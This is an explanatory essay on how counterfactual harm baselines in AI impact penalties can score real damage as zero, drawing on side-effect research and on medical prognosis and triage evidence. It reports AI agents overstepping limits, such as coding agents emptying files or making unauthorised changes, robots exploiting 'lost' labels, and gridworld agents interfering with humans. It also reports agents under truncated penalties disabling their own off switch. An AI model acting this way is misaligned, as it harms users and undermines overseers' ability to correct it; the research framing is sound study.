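# How counterfactual harm baselines can make additional harm look free

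## What is a harm baseline, and how can it make harm count as zero?

A harm baseline is the outcome we compare with an action's actual result to measure how much harm the action did. It is usually what would have happened if the agent (whoever or whatever acts) had done nothing. A driver who dents a parked car has done harm because the car would otherwise have stayed undamaged. But if the car was already on a scrapyard's crusher and would have been crushed later that day, the dent makes no difference to how the car ends up, so the harm measured against this baseline is zero.

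That zero is sometimes correct and sometimes based on a wrong forecast. In either case, people who hear that something is already lost may still avoid damaging it, out of doubt or habit. An AI system built to minimise measured harm has no such reason to spare it, and won't do so if that takes extra time or effort.

### Rewards, penalties and counterfactuals

In AI research, an agent is a program that chooses actions. Designers specify what they want through a reward, a number the program receives as it acts. Training optimises the agent, meaning that it shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever collects the most reward in total. But a reward covers only what its designer thought to include. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock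 the vase over. The designer can subtract points for that, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything. Leaving something out of the reward makes the agent indifferent to it, so the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

Researchers still find this kind of damage in the agents of 2026. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a request for a script that appends one file to another and can safely run more than once. The agent made it safe to rerun by emptying the source file. Leading coding agents completed 95% of the benchmark's tasks, but only 37% without causing the damage being tested for. The benchmark kept only tasks on which earlier agents had gone wrong, so the 37% figure does not estimate everyday behaviour. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs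 on email, calendar and ticket requests, again with traps built in. It counted any change the user had not authorised, regardless of what would otherwise have happened to the item.

A more general remedy is a penalty for changing the world more than the task needs, which researchers call an impact measure. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the agent a goal minus a scaled penalty, and saw at once that "low impact" means nothing without something to compare with. They chose the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the form that covers most later proposals:

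total reward = task reward − λ × (deviation of the actual state from the baseline state)

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that the rest of the penalty involves two separate decisions, the choice of baseline and the choice of deviation measure. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline state into a number.

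The baseline is normally a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. Nobody can observe it, so someone has to predict or simulate it. The actual state alone doesn't show whether the agent did harm. Six intact crates in a storeroom could be a bad result or a good one, depending on whether there would otherwise have been ten or none. The best achievable result isn't much help as a baseline either, since an agent can fall short of it and still do good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this point and therefore draws the line between beneficial and detrimental at the value the world would have had with no agent deployed.

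### The subtraction

Take a list of items. Let bᵢ be the value of item i in the baseline and uᵢ its actual value after the agent has acted, with 1 for intact and 0 for destroyed. Then

harm to item i = max(0, bᵢ − uᵢ)

and the total harm is the sum over all items. If a crate would have been whole (b = 1) and is now crushed (u = 0), the harm is 1. If it would have been whole and is whole, the harm is 0. The "max" means that gains never count as negative harm. Krakovna and colleagues call this deviation measure a truncated difference.

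A lost label is a record, made before the agent acts, that a person or thing will be lost whatever the agent does. In the formula, giving an item a lost label means setting bᵢ = 0. Since uᵢ cannot fall below 0, the difference bᵢ − uᵢ is never positive, and the harm is zero whatever the agent does. The exception is an item that can become worse than lost, such as a drum that poisons the floor once someone punctures it.

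The same subtraction is used in several fields, for different reasons. Designers of impact measures want to avoid penalizing an agent for changes it did not cause. Philosophers and statisticians want to separate the harm a doctor does from the harm the disease would have done anyway. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) built their definition in *Counterfactual harm* for that purpose, averaging max(0, baseline utility − actual utility) over the outcomes the patient might have had under a default action such as no treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning and measures each person's harm as how far their outcome falls short of the outcome under an alternative action. Military staffs also rely on a baseline when they estimate or report an attack's casualties and damage, because the figure depends on who and what they assume was there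 to be harmed.

Some current safety designs also contain the floor at zero. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a guardrail that withholds an AI system's answer if releasing it would make a designated harm too much more likely than staying silent would. Only the increase counts, and they acknowledge that this assumes silence is the cautious option. They measure the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches the scale near certainty, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to about 92%. An answer's added harm therefore counts as zero only when the harm under silence is already so close to certain that its probability reaches the cap they place on probabilities.

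### Ten crates and a flood

Ten crates are in a store, and a flood is coming. Six are on high ground and safe. The forecast rounds off the odds and labels the other four as lost, though each has a 30% chance of staying dry.

A robot has to cross the store, and its short route crushes three of the four labelled crates. The accounts list six survivors both before and after the robot crosses. Each crushed crate adds max(0, 0 − 0) = 0, so the measured harm is 0.

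However, the expected number of surviving crates has fallen from 6 + 4 × 0.3 = 7.2 before the robot moved to 6 + 1 × 0.3 = 6.3 with three of the four crushed. The robot has destroyed 0.9 of a crate on average, but none of this loss is counted as harm.

Increasing the penalty weight λ does not help, because λ × 0 is always 0. Suppose the robot loses one point per step, the short route takes ten steps, and a route around the crates takes fourteen. Going around loses four more points and avoids no penalty, so the robot goes straight over the crates. If the accounts had listed the four crates at 0.3 instead of 0, the short route would have carried an extra penalty of 0.9λ. With λ = 5, that is 4.5 points, which is more than the four points lost by going around, so the robot would have gone around with the same task and reward.

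### Gains, losses and totals

The truncated difference is one of several deviation measures. The absolute difference, |bᵢ − uᵢ|, penalizes every departure from the baseline, up or down. A net total sums bᵢ − uᵢ over all items, so gains cancel losses. The table compares these measures in the store example. The three middle columns assume the forecast is correct and count every labelled crate that the robot leaves alone as lost. The last column uses the real odds.

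| What the robot does | Truncated difference | Absolute difference | Net total | Expected survivors (7.2 if it does nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushes three labelled crates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Crushes one unlabelled crate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Carries one labelled crate to safety | 0 | 1 | −1 | 7.9 |
| Carries one labelled crate to safety, crushes one unlabelled crate | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6.9 |

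The first two rows describe almost the same real loss, but all three measures score the first 0 and the second 1, so choosing a different measure does not correct a wrong baseline.

They do go wrong in different ways in other cases. The absolute difference penalizes the robot for rescuing a crate. Lindner and colleagues make the general objection that impact can be neutral or positive, which a measure of size alone misses. Labelling crates as lost can also reward harm. Suppose the designer compares the fixed label with what is actually standing after the flood. A labelled crate that stays dry by luck then counts as a deviation of 1, so each labelled crate the robot leaves alone adds 0.3 to the expected penalty. Crushing three of them causes a real expected loss of 0.9 crates but lowers the expected penalty by 0.9, so the robot has a reason to make the forecast come true.

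Still, penalizing the absolute difference can keep an agent from disabling its own off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in one of their small simulated worlds, with a baseline of doing nothing from the start. Agents under the truncated versions of the two main penalties disabled the switch, and agents under the absolute versions left it alone. Staying switched on keeps more options open, which is a gain, and a truncated penalty ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing gains also hinders desirable change.

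A net total can hide harm, as in the bottom row of the table, where one rescue offsets one loss and the score is 0. (The store is actually 0.3 of a crate worse off, because the rescued crate had a 30% chance of surviving anyway, so the rescue was worth only 0.7.) Richens and colleagues give a medical example, in which a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have the same net total of thirty extra survivors per hundred patients, but the first saves thirty lives and harms nobody, while the second saves forty and kills twenty. Only ten of those twenty deaths count as harm, because the other ten patients would have died of the disease. Richens and colleagues prove that the net change always equals expected benefit minus expected harm,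 so an agent that maximises it will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, nonetheless defend the net total. They construct three options for tuberculosis that are equally good on average. If one compares them in pairs by how many patients end up worse off, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A rule that ranks options in a circle is a poor guide for a clinic. The objection is strongest against definitions that count the people harmed and ignore how badly they are harmed. If one weights losses and gains by size, and counts a loss as much as a gain of the same size, the circle disappears, but by the theorem of Richens and colleagues the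 result is the net total again.

### Indifference and seeking out

So far the robot has crushed labelled crates only because they were in its way. If we moved its destination to the other end of the store, the crates would be safe, because the robot gains nothing by crushing them.

The robot's behaviour changes when its task requires it to damage something. Suppose it has to break up a crate for planks to bridge a gap. With λ = 5, it loses five points for breaking an unlabelled crate and none for breaking a labelled one. If an unlabelled crate is right beside the gap and the nearest labelled one is four steps further away, the robot will go to the labelled one, because the extra steps lose it only four points. It now seeks out labelled crates because damaging them carries the smallest penalty of anything in the store. Moving the labels to other crates would show whether a robot is seeking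 out labelled crates or is merely indifferent to damaging them. A robot that seeks them out will follow the labels, while an indifferent one will still damage only what is on its path.

Richens and colleagues call an agent "harm seeking" if it will give up utility in order to cause more harm, and the robot with the planks does not do this. Its choice is sensible up to a point, because breaking a labelled crate loses 0.3 of a crate in expectation, while breaking an unlabelled one loses a whole crate. Its mistake is to count that 0.3 as zero. It would therefore break all four labelled crates to spare a single unlabelled one, losing 1.2 crates in expectation to save 1.

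In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a model in which people care about several attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and all of them draw on shared resources. They proved that if the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have finished optimising. A labelled crate is in much the same position, because the penalty no longer protects it and its planks and floor space are useful for other things.

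The argument depends on the shared resource, so it does not apply to a labelled crate in a corner that nobody needs. The theorem also does not show that mentioning an item is enough to make it safe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) relay Neth's criticism that the model considers only objectives that omit attributes, when an objective might also include every attribute in an oversimplified way. They also derive a condition under which such oversimplified objectives can be catastrophic too.

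## When is the zero correct, and does a mistake show?

The zero was wrong for the labelled crates because each still had a 30% chance of staying dry, but it can be correct in other cases. Suppose a satellite is minutes from burning up in the atmosphere and its operators have already downloaded all its data. If they destroy its last working instrument to get one more reading, nobody loses anything. A penalty would only stop them from getting that reading.

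### Five conditions

The zero is correct only if the loss is certain, complete, immediate, beyond rescue and independent of the agent. If any of these conditions fails, further damage can make the outcome worse while the formula still returns zero. In the crates example, the loss was not certain. The other conditions can fail even when the forecast of loss is accurate.

A loss is complete only if it leaves nothing else to lose. Suppose a vet expects a sick horse to die in its sleep tonight, but a handler's rough treatment makes it die tonight in pain. The number of deaths is the same either way, but the horse has suffered more than the vet expected.

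The measured harm can depend on the date at which we compare outcomes. Suppose a dog with a tumour has six good months left. Someone who kills it today takes those months away, but the dog would be dead in a year either way, so a comparison at that date shows no harm. With a late enough date, killing anyone would count as harmless, since everyone dies eventually. Adding up value over time avoids this. If a life or a thing is worth v per month and would have lasted T more months, the harm of destroying it now is v × T.

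Suppose a hiker is stuck on a ledge and will freeze overnight unless someone reaches her. If a rescue team might come, a good forecast already includes that chance. But if the agent is the only possible rescuer, the baseline leaves the rescue out, because it describes what happens when the agent does nothing. The forecast of her death is then accurate, but assigning zero harm to cutting her rope is still misleading, because the agent also gives up its own chance to save her.

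Finally, the zero is correct only if the loss would happen whatever the agent does. A landlord who stops repairing a house can't claim that demolishing it does the tenants no harm because it was going to collapse, when the lack of repairs is the reason it was going to collapse. The problem is less obvious in hospitals. John Kanter, a neurosurgeon at UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, says that after a severe brain injury "survival can depend on who is on call", since some doctors withdraw life support much earlier than others. A forecast that such a patient will die therefore depends partly on when the doctor would withdraw life support.

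All five conditions concern outcomes. They leave open whether one can wrong a person who is doomed anyway.

### The undercount

It is easy to work out how much harm a wrong label hides. Suppose item i has value vᵢ and a chance pᵢ of surviving if the agent leaves it alone. If the item has a lost label and the agent destroys it, the accounts miss an expected loss of pᵢ × vᵢ. For n destroyed items,

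uncounted harm = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a thousand items, worth 1 each, are labeled as certain to be lost anyway, when their average chance of survival is 5%. Destroying them all causes an expected loss of 1,000 × 0.05 = 50, but the accounts record a loss of zero. Each label looked reasonable, since on average it had a 95% chance of being right. But every error understates the loss, so the errors add up instead of canceling out.

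The expected loss is still 50 if all thousand items stand behind a single dam with a 5% chance of holding. Usually the items would have been lost anyway, but one time in twenty destroying them loses a thousand that would have survived. Anyone who reviews a single case will therefore probably find that the dam broke and conclude that the label was correct.

Averages can mislead if the items differ in value. Suppose 900 of the items are worth 1 and have no chance, while the other 100 are worth 10 and have a 50% chance. The average chance is still 5% and the average value is 1.9. Using these averages gives an undercount of 1,000 × 0.05 × 1.9 = 95, but the real figure is 100 × 0.5 × 10 = 500. This pattern is quite plausible, because people tend to protect their most valuable things best.

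Errors in the other direction mostly don't make up for this. A forecaster who rounds 5% down to 0 may also round 95% up to 100%, which overstates the harm of destroying the safe items. The two errors cancel on paper, but the agent avoids the items with a high penalty and destroys the ones with none, so the harm it actually does is mostly undercounted.

### Choosing among labels

An agent that minimises measured harm also has a tendency to find the labels that are wrong. This follows from the arithmetic.

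Let g be the reward the agent gains by destroying an item. With a correct baseline, the agent destroys the item only if g is greater than λpᵢvᵢ, the penalty for the expected loss. With a "lost" label, it does so whenever g is greater than 0. The label changes the agent's decision only when g lies between 0 and λpᵢvᵢ. If the item is doomed, pᵢ is 0 and this range is empty, so every item the agent destroys because of its label had some chance of surviving. The range widens with the size of the mistake. With λ = 5, it is 1.5 points wide for a crate with a 30% chance of surviving and 3 points wide for a crate with a 60% chance.

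The agent may also choose between labelled items. Suppose that of a thousand crates, 950 are certain to be lost and fifty are safe, so the average chance of survival is again 5%. A robot needs planks from fifty crates to build a bridge. If it picks at random, it destroys 2.5 safe crates on average. But the qualities that make a crate useful often help it survive, since solid crates provide good planks and withstand the water. A robot that looks for the best planks may well take exactly the fifty safe crates. It then destroys twenty times as many safe crates as it would by picking at random, and its measured harm is still zero.

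The robot needs no information about the forecaster's mistakes to do this, because it selects only for good wood. If it were selecting rotten wood for compost, the same process would lead it to the crates with correct labels, and if usefulness had nothing to do with survival, it would do no worse than random selection. Replacing every label with the average chance of 5% wouldn't help much, because the fifty solid crates would then count as a loss of only 2.5.

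### Labels that confirm themselves

Destroying the labelled items hides errors in the forecast. If the agent leaves a thousand of them alone, about fifty survive, which shows that their labels were wrong. If it destroys them all, the records contain a thousand predictions of loss and a thousand losses. A forecaster who learns from those records will conclude that such items never survive, and will label the next batch with more confidence.

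Doctors face this problem when they predict whether a patient will recover. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a 62-year-old man, Hans, who is in a coma after his heart stopped. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctor and family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. Mertens and colleagues think this decision can be highly reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will learn from the mistake.

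The same thing can happen with a statistical model used on many patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model to predict who will still be alive in six months and reserves the treatment for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get it. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now turning away the patients who would benefit and treating those who don't.

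An invented example shows how a model's record can improve when a hospital follows it. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. Discrimination, a common measure of such a model, is how often it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. While the hospital treats everyone, the model scores 0.60. Once the hospital follows the model, the score rises to 0.71, because the patients it ranked lower go untreated and die more often.

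van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen quite generally. They assume a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and a hospital that used to treat everybody. If the treatment harms neither group and the hospital now withholds it from the group with the worse forecast, the model's discrimination never falls. In their simulations it sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. They used no patient data, so the work doesn't show how often this happens in real hospitals. It does show that a good score after a model comes into use is no proof of safety. A bad score isn't proof of harm either, since a model that helps doctors save high-risk patients will make its own predictions look worse.

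Calibration, another standard check, compares predicted frequencies with observed ones. It would catch the radiotherapy model, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it comes into use has not changed anyone's outcome.

Mistakes in lost labels are harder to catch. A lost label predicts 0% survival, and after the agent has destroyed everything with that label, observed survival is 0%, so the prediction is perfectly calibrated. The prediction was wrong only beforehand, when 5% of the items would have survived. That error shows only if someone measured survival while the agent was leaving such items alone. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of care-givers and comparing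 their patients with those of the other care-givers.

### When life support ends

There is a lot of evidence on this problem from patients like Hans. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (2023), withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, and happens to 40% to 80% of revived patients who stay in a coma.

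In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate how many of these patients could have recovered. The study began with 2,391 patients who were comatose after cardiac arrest at one centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because the outlook for the brain seemed poor. Another 564 died of organ failure or a further arrest, and the study included them because doctors may have held back treatment from them too. Thirty-eight experts reviewed these 1,431 deaths in groups of three or four. Each expert separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

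At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more for 913 of the patients (63.8%). All the experts who reviewed the case put it at 1% or more for only 227 (15.9%), and all put it below 1% for 518. So the experts thought most of these patients had very little chance, but often disagreed about whether it was close enough to zero to ignore.

We can put these estimates into the undercount formula. The experts unanimously gave 18 patients at least a 10% chance of recovery, another 52 at least 5%, and another 157 at least 1%. Using the lowest figure in each group, and counting zero for the other 1,204 patients, gives 1.8 + 2.6 + 1.6, or about six expected recoveries. The real number could be much higher, or lower if the experts were too optimistic.

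Nobody can check which. The experts knew that the patients had died, and had themselves trained without seeing what happens when treatment continues. The researchers also had them assess thirty patients who had recovered, with the outcomes hidden, and the experts never put the chance of recovery at 25% or below. That is reassuring about clear cases but not about doubtful ones. Elmer and colleagues also point out that counting all 1,431 deaths as possible recoveries would raise the share of good outcomes from 26% to 86%, a range that the deaths alone can't narrow.

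A more direct test is to follow patients whose treatment continues. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them had a good outcome, which ranged from no symptoms to moderate disability. Being in a coma on the third day would therefore have been a very poor reason to label a patient as lost.

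But doctors have better evidence than that, and some labels of this kind do seem to be right. Goetze and colleagues looked at eye reflexes, brain waves, the brain's response to nerve stimulation and a blood marker of nerve damage. Sixteen patients had at least two bad results by day 14, and none of them had a good outcome. With so few patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about one in five. However, Goetze and colleagues cite larger studies from South Korea and Italy that found the same result, and withdrawal of life support affected the data much less there. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also describes patients who stayed on life support despite poor findings, none of whom made an unexpected late recovery.

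The accuracy of these tests depends heavily on when doctors do them. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first result from the two weeks instead of the last, the reflex test wrongly predicted a bad outcome for 18% of the patients who went on to do well, up from 3%. For the brain-wave test, the error rate rose from 0% to 10%. One patient who recovered had two bad results in the first week and none in the second.

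The study left out 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support early, so the recovery rate of one in three doesn't apply to all coma patients. Those 39 had test results at least as bad as the patients who did poorly, which suggests that their doctors mostly judged correctly. This isn't proof, because it assumes that the same results would have meant the same thing if treatment had continued.

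There is less reason to trust an early forecast for severe brain injuries caused by a blow to the head. A study led by Shawn Eagle at the University of Pittsburgh followed more than 500 such patients. Troy (2026), in *Pitt study underscores chance for independence after severe brain injury*, reports that about 38% of those who still needed round-the-clock help after three months became partly independent within two years. UPMC concluded in its press release that more than one in three patients could have reached partial independence had their life support continued. That goes too far if it means all the patients who died after withdrawal, because the 38% is a share of patients who were alive at three months, and some of those who died would not have lived that long even with continued life support.

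Still, the timing is worrying. In UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), Eagle says patients who recover well often don't start following commands until about two weeks after the injury, while doctors often withdraw life support within three days. Eagle also says withdrawal is sometimes the right decision.

*Glasgow coma scale-pupils at 24-hours as a reliable marker* (2026) describes 49 patients with the worst possible score for consciousness and pupil response. After 24 hours, 36 still had that score, and all of them died in hospital. Most met the criteria for brain death, so withdrawal of treatment doesn't explain most of these deaths. The other 13 had improved, and six of them survived. Labelling all 49 patients as lost when they arrived would have been wrong for those six, and waiting one day was enough to distinguish them from the 36.

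### Labels when resources are scarce

After a disaster, rescuers may not have time to wait, and there is a good case for labelling some people as unlikely to survive, because treating them can lead to the death of someone else who can't wait. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), a proposed US guideline for sorting the injured, includes an "expectant" category for people unlikely to survive, which rescuers mark in grey.

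Suppose a medic has one hour. One casualty needs all of it, and treatment would raise his chance of survival from 0% to 10%. Three others need twenty minutes each, and treatment would raise each one's chance from 30% to 80%. Treating the first casualty would save 0.1 lives on average, while treating the other three would save 1.5. Hospitals plan for shortages in a similar way. According to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, all US crisis standards prioritize the patients most likely to survive, rather than whoever arrived first, when intensive care is overwhelmed.

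Expectant patients aren't certain to die. In the 2008 guideline the label depends on the resources available, so the same injury may be labeled differently when there are sixteen ambulances instead of four. Rescuers therefore have to reassess expectant patients frequently as help arrives and relabel those they can now treat. The US military's guidance for sorting battlefield casualties, JTS/CoTCCC's *Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, similarly calls for continual reassessment and includes re-triage in the care of expectant casualties.

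People can easily forget that the label is conditional. In Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised*, a responder says a grey tag means "there's not any hope", but also remembers moving on to a patient for whom there were resources.

The labels can be badly wrong too. *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* (2009) applied a pandemic triage tool to the records of patients who had received intensive care. The tool would have put 93 of them in its lowest group at some point, and 30 of the 93 (32.3%) survived to leave hospital. If a hospital had followed the tool and all 93 had died, all 93 predictions would have looked correct in its records. Reassessment can add wrong labels as well as remove them. Nearly half of the 30 survivors would have entered the lowest group at a later check, because they hadn't improved enough after two or five days.

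The rules a hospital uses also matter. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two sets of rules to the same patients. One put 4.3% of admissions in the lowest priority group and the other 8.9%, and the two groups differed substantially in which patients they included.

Because her time is scarce, the medic should still treat the three casualties first. But scarcity only justifies spending her hour on someone else. It doesn't justify injuring the expectant casualty further, since that wouldn't free any time. When damage does free something useful, as when a robot breaks up a crate for planks, we have to compare the value of the planks with the crate's pᵢvᵢ, and labelling the crate "lost" removes pᵢvᵢ from the comparison.

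The medic doesn't need the zero either. If she writes down 10% for the first casualty, 1.5 is still more than 0.1, so she makes the same choice. And when a second medic arrives, they can see from the 10% that the first casualty is still worth treating.

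## What harm does an inaction baseline leave unpenalised?

AI impact measures with an inaction baseline deliberately assign zero penalty to harm that would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Some penalties lack this exemption, which gives agents a reason to interfere in other people's affairs.

Those penalties use a starting-state baseline, which compares the world now with the world when the agent began. This works if nothing changes unless the agent changes it. But the penalty also rises when other people or natural processes change things, such as when someone eats food or ice melts. The agent can keep the penalty down by preventing changes that it didn't cause and that nobody asked it to prevent, which researchers call interference. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind gave the example of someone about to eat a sandwich. Eating the sandwich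 removes every option that involves it, so an agent rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to take the sandwich away.

### Sushi on a conveyor belt

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues built a test for interference in a gridworld, a board on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square along, and a hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. On the way, it can avoid the sushi or knock the dish off the belt by stepping into its square. Both routes take the same number of steps.

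The researchers scaled the results so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 means the agent took the sushi. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. It had no reason to prefer either route, and mostly left the sushi alone. With a starting-state baseline, two of the penalties they tried, relative reachability and attainable utility, brought the score down to 0. With an inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1 under every penalty.

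For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour. None of the weights stopped the interference. Both routes earn the same 50 points, so even a small penalty for the eaten sushi is enough to make the agent interfere.

One penalty with a starting-state baseline did not cause interference. It measured only how hard it would be to return to the starting state, which the agent can never do in this world because the belt has moved on. The penalty is therefore stuck at its maximum and can't influence the agent's choice. Krakovna described this in the interview as an artefact of the gridworld.

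### Doing nothing as the baseline

To remove the reason for interfering, the baseline has to include the changes that would have happened anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein included them by using a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on as the baseline. They wanted to use ordinary conditional probabilities, which required some real chance of the AI staying off, so they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI's impact is the difference between what we should expect of the world if the signal arrives and if it doesn't. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, since people whose AI fails to start will probably try again.

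Krakovna and colleagues replaced the blocked signal with a policy of doing nothing. Their agent has an action with the same effect as being switched off for one step. Taking that action t times from the initial state gives the initial inaction baseline at time t. The human eats the sushi in this baseline too, so an agent that lets the human eat it has changed nothing relative to the baseline.

Lindner and colleagues point out that an idle agent isn't quite the same as no agent, because its presence alone can make a difference. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a game in which patterns of cells grow and die, except in the eight squares around the agent, so an agent that stands still freezes whatever is next to it. Marklund and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the world without the agent its own transition probabilities. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual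 Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) still uses a do-nothing action to decide which actions have side effects, comparing their effects on things such as databases and ledgers with its own.

### Relative reachability

The deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, relative reachability, treats harm as a loss of options:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s))

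Here S is the set of all possible states of the world, and |S| is the number of them. R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x, meaning how easily the agent could turn x into s if it did its best. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent could ever reach s and 0 if it couldn't. In the discounted version, R is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The formula averages the loss of reachability relative to the baseline over all states, counting any gain as zero.

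If the agent could not reach a state s from the baseline, R(baseline; s) is 0 and the term becomes max(0, 0 − R(actual; s)) = 0. The penalty for that state is therefore the same whether the agent keeps it within reach or makes it permanently unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues consider two vases that can't be mended if they break. The world has four possible states: both intact, only A intact, only B intact, and neither intact. If both vases would otherwise have survived and the agent breaks A, it can no longer reach "both intact" or "only A intact", so the penalty is 2/4. We can extend their example by supposing A was going to fall and break anyway. The right-hand column gives the penalty after the point when A would have broken.

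| What the agent does | Both vases would have survived | Vase A would have broken anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks A | 1/2 | 0 |
| Breaks B | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Breaks both | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Rescues A | – | 0 |
| Rescues A and breaks B | – | 1/4 |

The top row shows the zero. The second row shows that the penalty for breaking B is halved when A is doomed, although B was never in danger. This is because the measure counts combinations. If n items can each be intact or broken, there are 2ⁿ states, and if m of the items would have survived, breaking one of those m adds a penalty of 2ᵐ⁻¹/2ⁿ. For the ten crates in the store, the penalty for crushing one is 1/2 if none has lost its label. If four have lost their labels, the penalty for crushing one of the other six is 1/32. Each lost label halves the penalty for crushing each crate that still has its label. A designer could compensate with a larger λ,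 but the right λ would depend on how many items are going to be lost.

### When the penalty reaches zero

The penalty drops to zero only once the vase would have fallen anyway, because the penalty applies at every step and the baseline for step t is the world after t steps of inaction. Suppose the agent breaks vase A three steps before it would have fallen. For those three steps the baseline still contains an intact vase, so with λ = 5 the agent loses 3 × 5 × 1/2 = 7.5 points, and nothing after that. If A had been safe, the agent would have kept losing 2.5 points per step until the end of the episode.

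Labelling something as lost is cruder than measuring reachability, since the loss counts from the moment someone writes the label down. Reachability also depends on the best the agent could do, so a thing stays protected for as long as the agent could still save it. An agent that could rescue the hiker on the ledge would be penalised for cutting her rope at any step before it was too late to rescue her.

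A harm goes entirely unpenalised only if the thing harmed still exists after the time it would have been lost in the baseline. This can happen because the forecast was wrong, as with the crates. Krakovna and colleagues ruled out forecasting errors in their 2018 experiments by giving the agent a perfect model of what inaction leads to.

Harm can also go unpenalised because the agent has kept the thing it harms alive. Suppose a robot has watered a greenhouse for a year. In its initial inaction baseline the plants died in the first month, so it can now trample them without penalty. The longer the robot works, the less the baseline resembles the real greenhouse. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna gave this growing difference as one reason she was dissatisfied with the initial inaction baseline.

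### The future-task filter

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, arrived at nearly the same penalty from a different starting point. They argue that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their agent therefore gets a bonus, on top of its task reward, for being able to complete a future task drawn at random. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and it is worth γⁿ if it would take n steps and 0 if it is impossible.

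This bonus alone causes interference. In the paper's smallest example, the world has two states, and if the agent does nothing, the world moves from the first to the second and stays there. An agent that collects only the bonus will keep the world in the first state unless the second is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely to be the future task's goal, or a hundred times as likely when γ = 0.99.

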